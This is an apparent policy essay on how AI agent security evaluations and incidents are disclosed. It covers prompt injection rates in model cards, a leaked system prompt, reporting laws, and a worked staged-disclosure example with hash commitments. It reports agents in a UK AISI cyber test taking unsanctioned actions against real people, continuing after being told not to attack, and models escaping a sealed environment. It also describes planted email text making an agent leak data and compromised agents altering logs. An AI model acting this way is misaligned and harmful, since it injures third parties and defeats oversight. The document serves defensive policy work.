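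Anthropic's next card, for Fable 5.2, again has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic published a system prompt of 31,881 characters on the day it released the model. The Chinese news article *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that a hacker known as Pliny posted a text of 953,659 characters the same day, supposedly the full system prompt and tool definitions. About 330,000 of those characters were definitions of 128 tools.

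凤凰网 concluded that Anthropic had published less than 3.4% of the instructions. That comparison is shaky because the two texts may belong to different products. Pliny reportedly got the longer text from Claude Code, while Anthropic's published prompts are for its Claude apps. An extracted prompt can also contain errors. But if the longer text is even roughly genuine, the published prompt omits most of what shapes the agent's behaviour, so nobody could rebuild the whole agent from it.

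The longer text would also be a reason for developers to date any prompt they publish. According to the same article, the prompt that leaked when Fable 5 came out five months earlier had about 120,000 characters. A tester who used it to study Fable 5.2 would be working with a prompt an eighth as long as the newer one.

### An open-weight developer

Developers that release their model's weights for download are in a different position. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model built for coding and other agent tasks. It includes a section on prompt injection and outside testing. Gray Swan attacked Beam with its automated attacker, Shade, ran its prompt injection benchmark, and held a public bug bounty. Irregular, another outside evaluator, tested the model's hacking abilities.

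Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat a test on the same version years later, which customers cannot do with a hosted model once its developer has retired it. But the developer of an open-weight model has no control over safeguards, because whoever runs the model can remove them. The attack success rate without safeguards therefore matters most to operators, at least until they have tested their own protections.

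When the attacker is automated, readers also need to know which models it trained against. An attacker that has learned the weaknesses of other models may miss those of a new one, and its low success rate would then partly reflect its training rather than the new model's security. The attack texts in QueryIPI lost most of their effect when Xie and colleagues tried them on other models, although an attacker that can adapt would probably lose less.

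Reflection's headline safety result is that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe how Beam responds to its own user's requests in conversation. A model could do well on both and still follow instructions planted in a web page.

### What government institutes ask for and share

In guidance from late 2025, CAISI encouraged evaluators to share their transcripts. It was mainly concerned with cheating, in which an agent gets a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer online. The public can spot cheating only if it can see what the agent did. Submissions to SWE-bench, a coding test, came with public logs, so when people discovered that agents could find solutions in the history of the software they were repairing, they could check the logs to see which scores this had affected.

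CAISI had been running one version of SWE-bench with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The test's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting, and CAISI too noticed the difference only when it read the others' transcripts.

If evaluators can't share every transcript, CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset, which lets them keep some tasks private for future tests. If they can't share any, for example because of commercial secrecy, they can publish the configurations and explain how they reviewed the transcripts.

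This advice needs some adjustment for security tests, because the transcripts contain the attacks and a representative subset would include successful ones. An evaluator could remove the attack text and leave the agent's actions, but readers would have to trust that the attack was serious. CAISI's fallback, describing the review, is easier to follow because it gives an attacker very little. The evaluator might state how it confirmed that each attack reached the agent, how many transcripts people read, and how often those people disagreed with the automated scoring.

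CAISI's own review used several AI models to flag suspicious transcripts, and people then checked the results. The models worked better when they had the intended solution to each task and examples of what to look for. Transcripts from prompt injection tests contain text written to manipulate a language model, so evaluators who use this method on them should at least check that the reviewing models aren't following it.

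The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes have published much more of a test's design. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes 12 tasks in which nobody attacks the agent. The tasks test whether the agent passes on information it shouldn't, for example when it prepares a new employee's welcome email from files that also contain private information. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

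The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main scoring criteria, then each built its own version of the test. Both used a language model to play the user, but in Korea's version the agent had to call the user as a tool, while Singapore's harness alternated between the agent and the user. Baek and colleagues kept such differences on purpose to see whether they affected the findings. A developer's card normally reports one implementation, so readers can't tell whether a result would hold if someone else built the test.

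Baek and colleagues also scored safety and correctness separately, using between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. If an agent never sent an email, they marked the criteria about the email's contents as "not applicable", left them out of the safety score, and tracked how often this happened. For example, an agent might give up so early that only two of a task's ten safety criteria apply. If it meets both, its safety score is 100%, but the eight criteria marked "not applicable" show that its safety was barely tested.

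The tasks contain no attacks, so publishing them gives an attacker little. The institutes could describe the scenarios, tool connections and scoring while largely avoiding the dilemma that Gray Swan handled by giving different readers different parts of its data. Tests of ordinary mistakes are a good first step for evaluators towards publishing more, although they can't replace tests that include an attacker.

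### Reporting standards

Several organisations have proposed what an evaluation report should contain, but none of the best-known proposals was designed for prompt injection. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, issued draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results with their uncertainty. The guidance suits a fixed set of tasks better than an adaptive attacker, who creates a different test for every agent.

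STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It calls for developers to report how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how the results affected the developer's decisions. Developers aren't expected to publish hazardous test material. Most of these items would also apply to agent security tests, where the item on testers' effort would cover the attacker's skill, attempts and knowledge of the system.

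Current cards can cover an area at length without saying what result would have changed the release decision. Reviewing the biological results for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz complained that readers need "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Similarly, if a developer reports a 2% hijacking rate and releases the agent, customers would learn more from knowing whether 5% would have stopped the release, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

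Many developers publish far less than these standards call for. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., February 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. These counts are several months old, and developers may have run tests that they didn't publish. Even so, the debate over releasing full configurations concerns a minority of agents, because most developers in the index had published no results that a configuration could help explain.

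### Which figures can be compared

The developers' results don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 is safer, because OpenAI replayed known attacks through connectors, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to a browser agent. If OpenAI's 0.963 means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded, that rate is about one-eighth of Opus 4.8's 31.5% and about seven times its 0.5%, but neither ratio measures the models' relative safety.

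Comparing rates within one test is much more reliable than comparing them across tests. Anthropic's two browser rates for Opus 4.8 show how much its safeguards helped against the attacks tested, as Meta's two rates do for LlamaFirewall. Neither pair shows how well the same safeguards would work on another developer's model.

The benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside evaluator, gives the best evidence of change over time. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. The rate later fell to 1.0% against Fable 5.1. This trend is more convincing than the fall in Anthropic's browser results because the same company ran the benchmark each time. Small gaps mean less, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, scored 2.6% and 2.8%.

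Gray Swan's benchmark is also the closest thing to a fair comparison between developers, but it can support only large differences because the safeguards on other companies' models are uncertain. It can also correct the impression left by a model card. Google gave no injection rate for Gemini 3, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was later the most robust model in the benchmark from any developer other than Anthropic. A missing figure therefore isn't evidence that an agent is weak, though it is a good reason to ask Google for one.

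## What incident reports contain and who reads them

Before a security test begins, an agent's developer can decide what to record. When someone hijacks an agent in real use, the organisation running it has only the evidence it happened to keep, and it must decide what to tell the vendor, the authorities and the public. It may need a complete record to work out what went wrong, even if a regulator sees only part of that record and the public sees almost none.

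### What to record about a compromised agent

No reporting standard yet covers attacks on AI agents, so Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a preliminary list of what to record. The table groups their main items.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it can help an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The conversation with the user and the agent's reasoning text | When the agent departed from the user's request |
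| Outside data | The origin and version of everything the agent read | Where the planted text came from |
| Memory | Everything the agent read from memory or wrote to it | Whether an attacker planted the instruction in an earlier session |
| Tools | The available tools, their versions, and every call the agent made | Whether a tool was faulty or the agent misused a sound one |
| Permissions and identity | Whose account the agent used, and its login tokens | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
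| Autonomy | What the agent was allowed to do without approval, and what it did | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |
| Delegation | The chain of people and agents that passed on the task | Who started the harmful action |
| Other agents | The messages between agents and the protocols they used | Whether the instruction spread from one agent to another |

For tools and autonomy, the list covers both what the design allowed and what happened, because the two can differ. Suppose an agent writes code that makes private data public. The company may need better reviews if a person approved the code before it went live, or may need to restrict the agent's permissions if the agent published the code by itself.

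Some of this evidence disappears quickly, since planted text may be in the agent's input only while the agent is running. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that its logging rules don't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short. If an email in January plants a false instruction in an assistant's memory and the assistant acts on it in September, an operator that deletes its logs after six months will have a record of the harmful action but not of the email that caused it.

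Nobody could safely publish the whole record. The login tokens might let a reader impersonate the agent, and the messages may include private information about people not involved in the attack. Privacy law also discourages organisations from collecting more personal data than they need, and it is an open question how to balance that against the needs of an investigation.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying a report's level of detail depending on whether it is for the public, someone trying to reproduce the incident, or a court. They would generally replace free text with standard categories, each broad enough to include many incidents. Otherwise, a combination such as "hospital, scheduling agent, altered memory" could identify the victim. But from a report made up of broad categories, other operators might learn that agents like theirs have failed without learning which permission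 to remove.

### Attackers who plan for the report

An attacker who knows what a reporting scheme collects can try to design an attack that won't show up in it. For example, if a scheme records tool calls but not memory, attackers have a reason to work through memory. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Keeping the reporting form secret is a poor defence, because organisations need to see it to fill it in. It would be safer to keep complete logs where the agent can't change them, so that knowing the form doesn't help an attacker much.

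Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone might provoke an incident to make a company disclose secrets. For example, a competitor could hijack the company's agent just seriously enough to trigger a mandatory report, then read the report to learn how the agent works. This risk is a reason to limit what the published version includes, even when the regulator needs more detail.

Publishing only totals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the published total for one category is 12 incidents, and a competitor filed 11 of those reports itself under false names, it learns that one other organisation reported an incident of that kind and may be able to guess which.

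These warnings are expert judgements about what could happen. Pustozerova and colleagues give no example of an attacker exploiting a reporting scheme in either way, and they note that documented attacks on AI systems in operation are relatively rare. The warnings are better reasons to design reporting carefully than to avoid it.

### What existing forms collect

Most existing forms ask for much less than this. In the study that introduced FLARE-AI, a new reporting system, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields. The longest, for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

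A longer form gives the recipient more information but discourages people from filling it in. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text.

This gap is especially serious for agents. Bagmar and Saraf found that the same model could catch an attack in one harness and miss it in another. If a report names only the model, the developer may not be able to reproduce the problem, or may look for the fault in the wrong place.

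Recipients also said they need to know whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, because this affects which reports they handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this. Just three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

Eight of the systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. They suggest that commercial rivalry discourages sharing. Sharing matters because some attacks that worked on one developer's model in the Gray Swan competition also worked well on others.

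FLARE-AI lets a reporter fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the form then shows only the relevant fields.

The system doesn't store reports by default, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Each additional recipient still adds a place from which a report could leak. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers, but they haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system also doesn't prepare the reports that regulators require.

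### Who receives reports under the law

The table gives the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems | Serious harm involving a high-risk AI system | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers |
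| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, Commitment 9 | Voluntary code, final since July 2025 | A serious incident involving a model that poses "systemic risk" | AI Office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Start date of 11 September 2026 | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
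| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU has deferred the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The logging rules are among the deferred requirements, so on paper providers will have to report incidents before they have to keep the evidence that a good report needs.

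The duty to report under Article 73 also depends on harm. If a researcher shows that an agent can be hijacked, or an attacker hijacks one without causing the kinds of harm the act lists, the provider doesn't have to report it.

The code of practice is more detailed, but it covers only the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not every company that builds an agent on one. According to the code, developers can't fully reconstruct an incident afterwards, so they need to decide in advance what to record.

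The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software, though a purely hosted service may fall outside it. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives the notification can delay sharing it with other countries' teams for security reasons. This is a form of staged disclosure in which the state decides who learns about the flaw and when.

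The American laws mainly cover catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which enacted SB 315, excludes the risk from information a model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway, but the law applies it to a model's output, not to a published evaluation.

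Developers in California normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A report could meet those requirements without including a system prompt or a list of tools.

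SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the public can't request them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state may share them with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. That list doesn't include other developers and operators, even though their systems may have the same weakness.

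New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

EchoLeak would probably not have triggered a report under any of these rules, because no customer is known to have been harmed. Vendors' own disclosure channels therefore matter more than AI incident laws for most weaknesses that researchers find.

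### What developers may redact

The same laws also require developers to publish some documents, but allow redactions. SB 53 permits "necessary redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, or national security" in its transparency documents, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. Developers must explain what they redact and keep the unredacted records for five years, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation.

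Requiring a developer to explain each redaction could help readers, because the developer couldn't as easily present a commercial secret as a danger to the public. But readers would learn little from an explanation as broad as "security", and they would still have to trust the developer unless someone independent compared the redacted and unredacted versions.

Illinois adds annual independent audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written in June 2026 before the governor signed the bill, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state, and keep the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model plus five years. State officials would therefore start with the same redacted text as the public, although the auditor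 would have seen more.

### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

An incident report can be misleading if it leaves out the configuration. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge when some of them took harmful actions against real people and organisations. Because nobody had hijacked the agents, Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish cases like this from attacks on agents, but suggest that the same description of an agent could be used for both.

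UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. It published the report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem.

According to the report, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of the isolated environment. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, and customers could not buy the models in the tested configurations. Without these details, a reader might conclude that the agents had escaped from a sealed test, or that a product on sale had attacked the public.

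In some runs, an error in the task prompt made the agent wrongly believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. UK AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. These details make the incident weaker evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use. But they don't fully explain the behavior, since an agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

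Overall, 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action, but the rate varied by model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The figure was one of 35, or 3%, for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

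Other companies reported similar-sounding incidents at about the same time, but the causes differed. In Anthropic's cases, a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup connected its models to the internet. Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had more reason to think the systems they reached weren't real. OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment.

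The remedy depends on which of these happened. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, Anthropic needed to check that its barrier was closed, and UK AISI needed to make a better decision about whether to have one. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped the incidents together despite these differences. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

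### Who saw what

UK AISI gave different readers different information. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, where some of the activity took place. GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute's public account describes the type of project an agent targeted but doesn't name the project.

Access to the transcripts was more limited. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that a small number of researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted versions, while a larger group could read copies with the sensitive information removed. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that METR can do its own review.

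Keeping the full transcripts let researchers test an explanation for the incident. Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task just before the most serious action, using simulated tools with no internet connection. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, all suggesting or stating that the target was a real person who was not part of the test.

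Mythos 5 went ahead in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When asked directly, it usually said that the action would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore probably doesn't fully explain its behaviour, although the simulated tools may have affected the results. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation.

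A reader with only the August report could not have run this experiment, but other evaluators could learn from the incident without seeing the transcripts or knowing how the agents carried out their attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of its unreleased models to keep cyber tests offline by default, check that each challenge has a solution, state what is off limits, and monitor the agent as it works. UK AISI made similar changes and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

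### The comparison with aviation

UK AISI chose to report an incident that made its own testing look careless. Organisations with more to lose may stay silent, particularly if a report could reveal trade secrets or lead to punishment. The EU has tried to solve this problem in aviation through Regulation 376/2014, which requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and other staff to report certain safety events and lets them report others voluntarily. The regulation requires identifying details to be removed and generally protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those guilty of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

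Pustozerova and colleagues cite this system as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of the person reporting, and they suggest something similar for Article 73. Fair treatment would help an engineer who discovers that a test was connected to the internet by mistake and may fear being blamed. Aviation also collects reports of events that could have caused an accident but didn't. A comparable rule for AI would cover the UK AISI incident and many agent hijackings that Article 73 leaves out.

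The comparison with aviation works less well for deliberate attacks. Most aviation safety reports concern problems such as bad weather, tired crews and faulty parts, which don't become more dangerous when an airline describes them. A detailed report of a successful prompt injection, however, could help someone repeat it. An AI reporting scheme would therefore have to protect the technical details as well as the person who reported them.

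AI agent incidents are also harder to anonymize than aviation incidents. An aviation report can leave out the pilot's name and still include the type of aircraft and the fault, which is what other airlines need to know. With an AI agent, other operators often need to know the model version, harness and tools, but these details may also identify the vendor. Removing them protects the vendor but leaves out much of what other operators could learn from the incident.

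Aviation authorities license airlines and register aircraft, so they can find out who flies a particular type and warn them. No one keeps an equivalent register of the companies that run agents on a particular model and harness. The model's developer may know many of these companies, but the report may be about that developer.

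## Deciding item by item: a worked example

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a customer-service email agent in December 2026. A vendor built the agent on another developer's model and runs the harness on its own servers. 400 firms use the agent to answer their customers. The evaluator finds that planted text in an email can make the agent forward customers' private data to a stranger. Any firm can turn off forwarding or require an employee to approve it, but only the vendor can change the harness.

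Official guidance gives the evaluator only an outline. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026), which excludes both tests of agents and tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is more useful here. It makes openness the default but asks evaluators to decide separately what to share with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer or owner.

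### What to do with each item

The decisions below are one reasonable answer for this case. "After a fix" means after the vendor has changed the harness so the agent can send data only to addresses the firm has approved. The last three columns show how supporters of each view would likely respond.

| Item | Decision | Reason | Full publication | Withholding | Staged disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
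| Notice naming the product, the danger and the permission to turn off | Publish now | Firms can protect themselves the same day | Publish, but it is too little alone | Publish, since it contains no attack | Publish before anything else |
| Model and harness versions, test dates | Publish now | Firms can see whether the result applies to them | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Overall success rate, number of attempts, scoring rule | Publish now | Readers can't interpret the result without them | Publish | Publish | Publish |
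| Which safeguards were on | Publish now | The rate may belong to the bare model or to the product | Publish | Publish in general terms | Publish |
| Who paid for the test | Publish now | Readers can judge the evaluator's interests | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Publish after a fix | They help attackers tailor an attack, and firms can act without them | Publish now, since attackers can extract them | Keep private | Publish after the fix or on a set date |
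| Scenarios and scoring code | Publish most after a fix | Outsiders can look for mistakes | Publish all now | Describe them only | Publish most, keep some for future tests |
| Transcripts | Share under restriction | They contain the attacks | Publish now | Show the vendor only | Publish an edited sample after the fix |
| Working attack texts | Share under restriction | They may work on other products | Publish now | Show the vendor only | Publish once they fail on current models |
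| Monitor triggers and classifier thresholds | Share under restriction | They show what the vendor will miss | Publish, since controls should survive exposure | Keep private | Show an auditor |
| Each firm's name and settings | Never release | They identify the easiest targets | Publish totals | Keep private | Tell each firm about its own |
| Passwords, access keys and customers' data | Never release | Nobody needs them to check the result | Remove them | Remove them | Remove them |

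The evaluator should report the flaw to the vendor before publishing the notice, and the notice should give the date the evaluator will publish the prompt and tool definitions. If the vendor misses that date, the evaluator can publish them anyway and still withhold the attack texts.

The attack texts stay restricted even after the fix, because the fix changes only this vendor's harness. The vendor, the model's developer and an independent tester all need access to the texts.

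Some items reveal more together than separately, and ISED advises evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the details they release. Suppose the attack worked in 90% of scenarios about refunds and 2% of scenarios about opening hours. Publishing the rate for each named scenario would show attackers where to start. The evaluator could instead publish the overall rate and the spread between scenarios now, then add the scenarios' names after the fix.

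Publishing the scenarios also creates a risk unrelated to attackers, because developers may train their next models on them. ISED warns that holding back a small part of a test may not be enough, since developers can use the published part to generate similar material. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing task solutions only on request. An evaluator could do the same with some of its scenarios, but it would have to decide whose requests to accept.

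### Weighing harm against benefit

A simple calculation shows what the decision on the system prompt and tool definitions depends on. All the inputs are illustrative, apart from the rise in success, which is the average from Xie and colleagues' 2025 experiment on simulated coding agents:

extra harm = attacks × share of attackers who lacked the configuration × rise in success × loss per success

With 1,000 attacks, a rise of 0.5 in the success rate and a loss of $2,000 per success, the extra harm from publication is $1 million times the share of attackers who lacked the configuration. Publication therefore costs $100,000 if a tenth of them lacked it and $800,000 if eight in ten did.

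To estimate the benefit, suppose 5% of the 400 firms act on the report and each avoids a $10,000 loss. Together, those 20 firms avoid $200,000 in losses. Publishing therefore does more good than harm only if fewer than 20% of attackers lacked the configuration.

A partial release can do better than publishing everything or nothing. Suppose the notice alone raises attackers' success by only 0.05, because it reveals that the product is weak but not how to attack it. Suppose it also brings four-fifths of the benefit, since most firms only need to know which permission to turn off. The table compares this release with full publication before and after a fix, which is assumed to cut both the rise in attackers' success and the firms' benefit by nine-tenths.

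| Release | Extra harm if 10% lacked the configuration | Extra harm if 80% lacked it | Benefit | Share at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full configuration, before the fix | $100,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 0.2 |
| Notice only, before the fix | $10,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 | None, as the benefit is always larger |
| Full configuration, after the fix | $10,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 0.2 |

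With these numbers, the notice is worth publishing whatever attackers already know. Publishing the full configuration too adds $40,000 of benefit, but also adds harm of $900,000 times the share of attackers who didn't already have it. That is worthwhile only if the share is below about 4%. Supporters of full publication could reasonably argue that the share is that low for an agent whose prompt is already in a public collection.

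The last row shows that a fix doesn't automatically justify publishing. The fix reduces the harm that publishing could do, but firms that are already protected also have less to gain from the details. Publishing after a fix is easier to justify if it has another benefit, such as letting buyers check the vendor's claims. If that benefit were worth $60,000, the break-even share after the fix would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Before the fix, the same $60,000 would raise it only to 0.26.

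The result also depends heavily on the rise in success, which varied widely between the agents that Xie and colleagues tested. The break-even share before the fix would be 1 with their smallest rise (0.1), so publication could never do net harm, and about 0.11 with their largest (0.87). An evaluator who can run the attack with and without the configuration should use their own figure.

The benefit needs the same scrutiny as the harm. The vendor can privately email all 400 of its customers. If 15 of the 20 firms would have acted on that email, publication protects only five more, so the benefit falls to $50,000 and the break-even share to 0.05.

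The calculation also assumes that publication doesn't attract new attackers. If publication led to 100 more attacks, and 70% of them succeeded, as in the coding-agent experiment, the extra loss would be $140,000, which would cancel most of the benefit.

Some effects are hard to quantify, such as whether publication will push this vendor to fix the next flaw faster or help another vendor find the same mistake in its own agent. The losses and benefits also go to different people. A firm that reads the report can turn off forwarding, but the customers whose data leaks can't, and may not know that an AI agent reads their emails. The calculation is most useful for showing which unknown matters most, which here is the share of attackers who already have the configuration. The evaluator can investigate this by searching public prompt collections and trying to extract the prompt.

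### Making a withheld file checkable later

If the evaluator withholds the system prompt until the fix, readers may wonder whether the version it later publishes is the one it tested. To reassure them, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt now and the prompt itself later. A good hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and it is practically impossible to find a second file that gives the same string. Once the prompt is public, anyone can recompute its hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

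The evaluator should first combine the file *m* with a long random value *r*, and publish

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Without the random value, an attacker could test guesses against the published string. Suppose an attacker has a leaked copy of the prompt and is unsure only about 20 on-off settings. That leaves 2^20, or about a million, possible files, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within seconds to see which one matches. A random value of 256 bits multiplies the possibilities by about 10^77. The evaluator keeps it secret, then gives both the value and the file to an auditor, or to everyone after the fix.

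Anthropic already uses hashes in this way for software flaws, though not for agent configurations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*) could describe very few of the flaws the model had found, because over 99% were still unpatched. They published hashes of some of the reports and demonstrations, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

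By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had 7,349 hashes in a public ledger. Each entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, and names the affected project when the disclosure period ends.

The file's format matters because an extra space would change the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) therefore specifies the order of the fields, the spacing and the text encoding. The listed fields do not include a random value. Its absence is probably a small risk for a long technical report that nobody could guess, but a larger one for a configuration that has partly leaked.

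Anthropic's file also contains a hash of the demonstration instead of the demonstration itself, so Anthropic can reveal the report without releasing a working exploit. The evaluator of the email agent could do the same by hashing the system prompt, tool definitions, attack texts and transcripts separately, each with its own random value. It could then reveal the prompt after the fix and keep the attack texts restricted.

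A matching hash proves that the file existed in exactly that form when the hash was published, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could even be empty. The hash also can't show that the evaluator used the configuration in the file. To check this, an auditor would have to compare the file with the software's own record of the runs, and preferably repeat some of them.

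An evaluator could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten configurations and later revealing only the most flattering one. Readers can guard against this if the evaluator describes what each hash stands for and never deletes one. Anthropic keeps withdrawn hashes in its ledger, but an entry withdrawn before its details became public shows only the hash and the date, so outsiders can't check what was in the file.

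The date needs independent support too. Anthropic takes the date of each commitment from its own records, and notes that this date can be earlier than when it computed the hash or first listed it. An evaluator can avoid doubts about the date by giving a copy of the hash to an archive or auditor on the day of the test.

Finally, publishing a hash doesn't oblige anyone to reveal the file. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written about three weeks after the ledger's launch, lists ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed. Another 168 were due to reach it within a month. The auditor who holds the email agent's files should therefore have permission to publish them if the evaluator misses its disclosure date.

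### Common reporting failures

Even a carefully staged report can mislead if the model's name doesn't identify a fixed version. *Changelog* (OpenAI, 2026) records that OpenAI put a new model behind the name "chat-latest" on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. If the email agent used that name, a test on 1 October would describe a different model from the one customers had a week later. Google also changes the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" at each new release. It gives two weeks' notice by email, but a later reader of the evaluation won't have seen that email.

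Readers can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to one fixed model, but "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluator should look up which version the name pointed to on the day of the test and report its full identifier.

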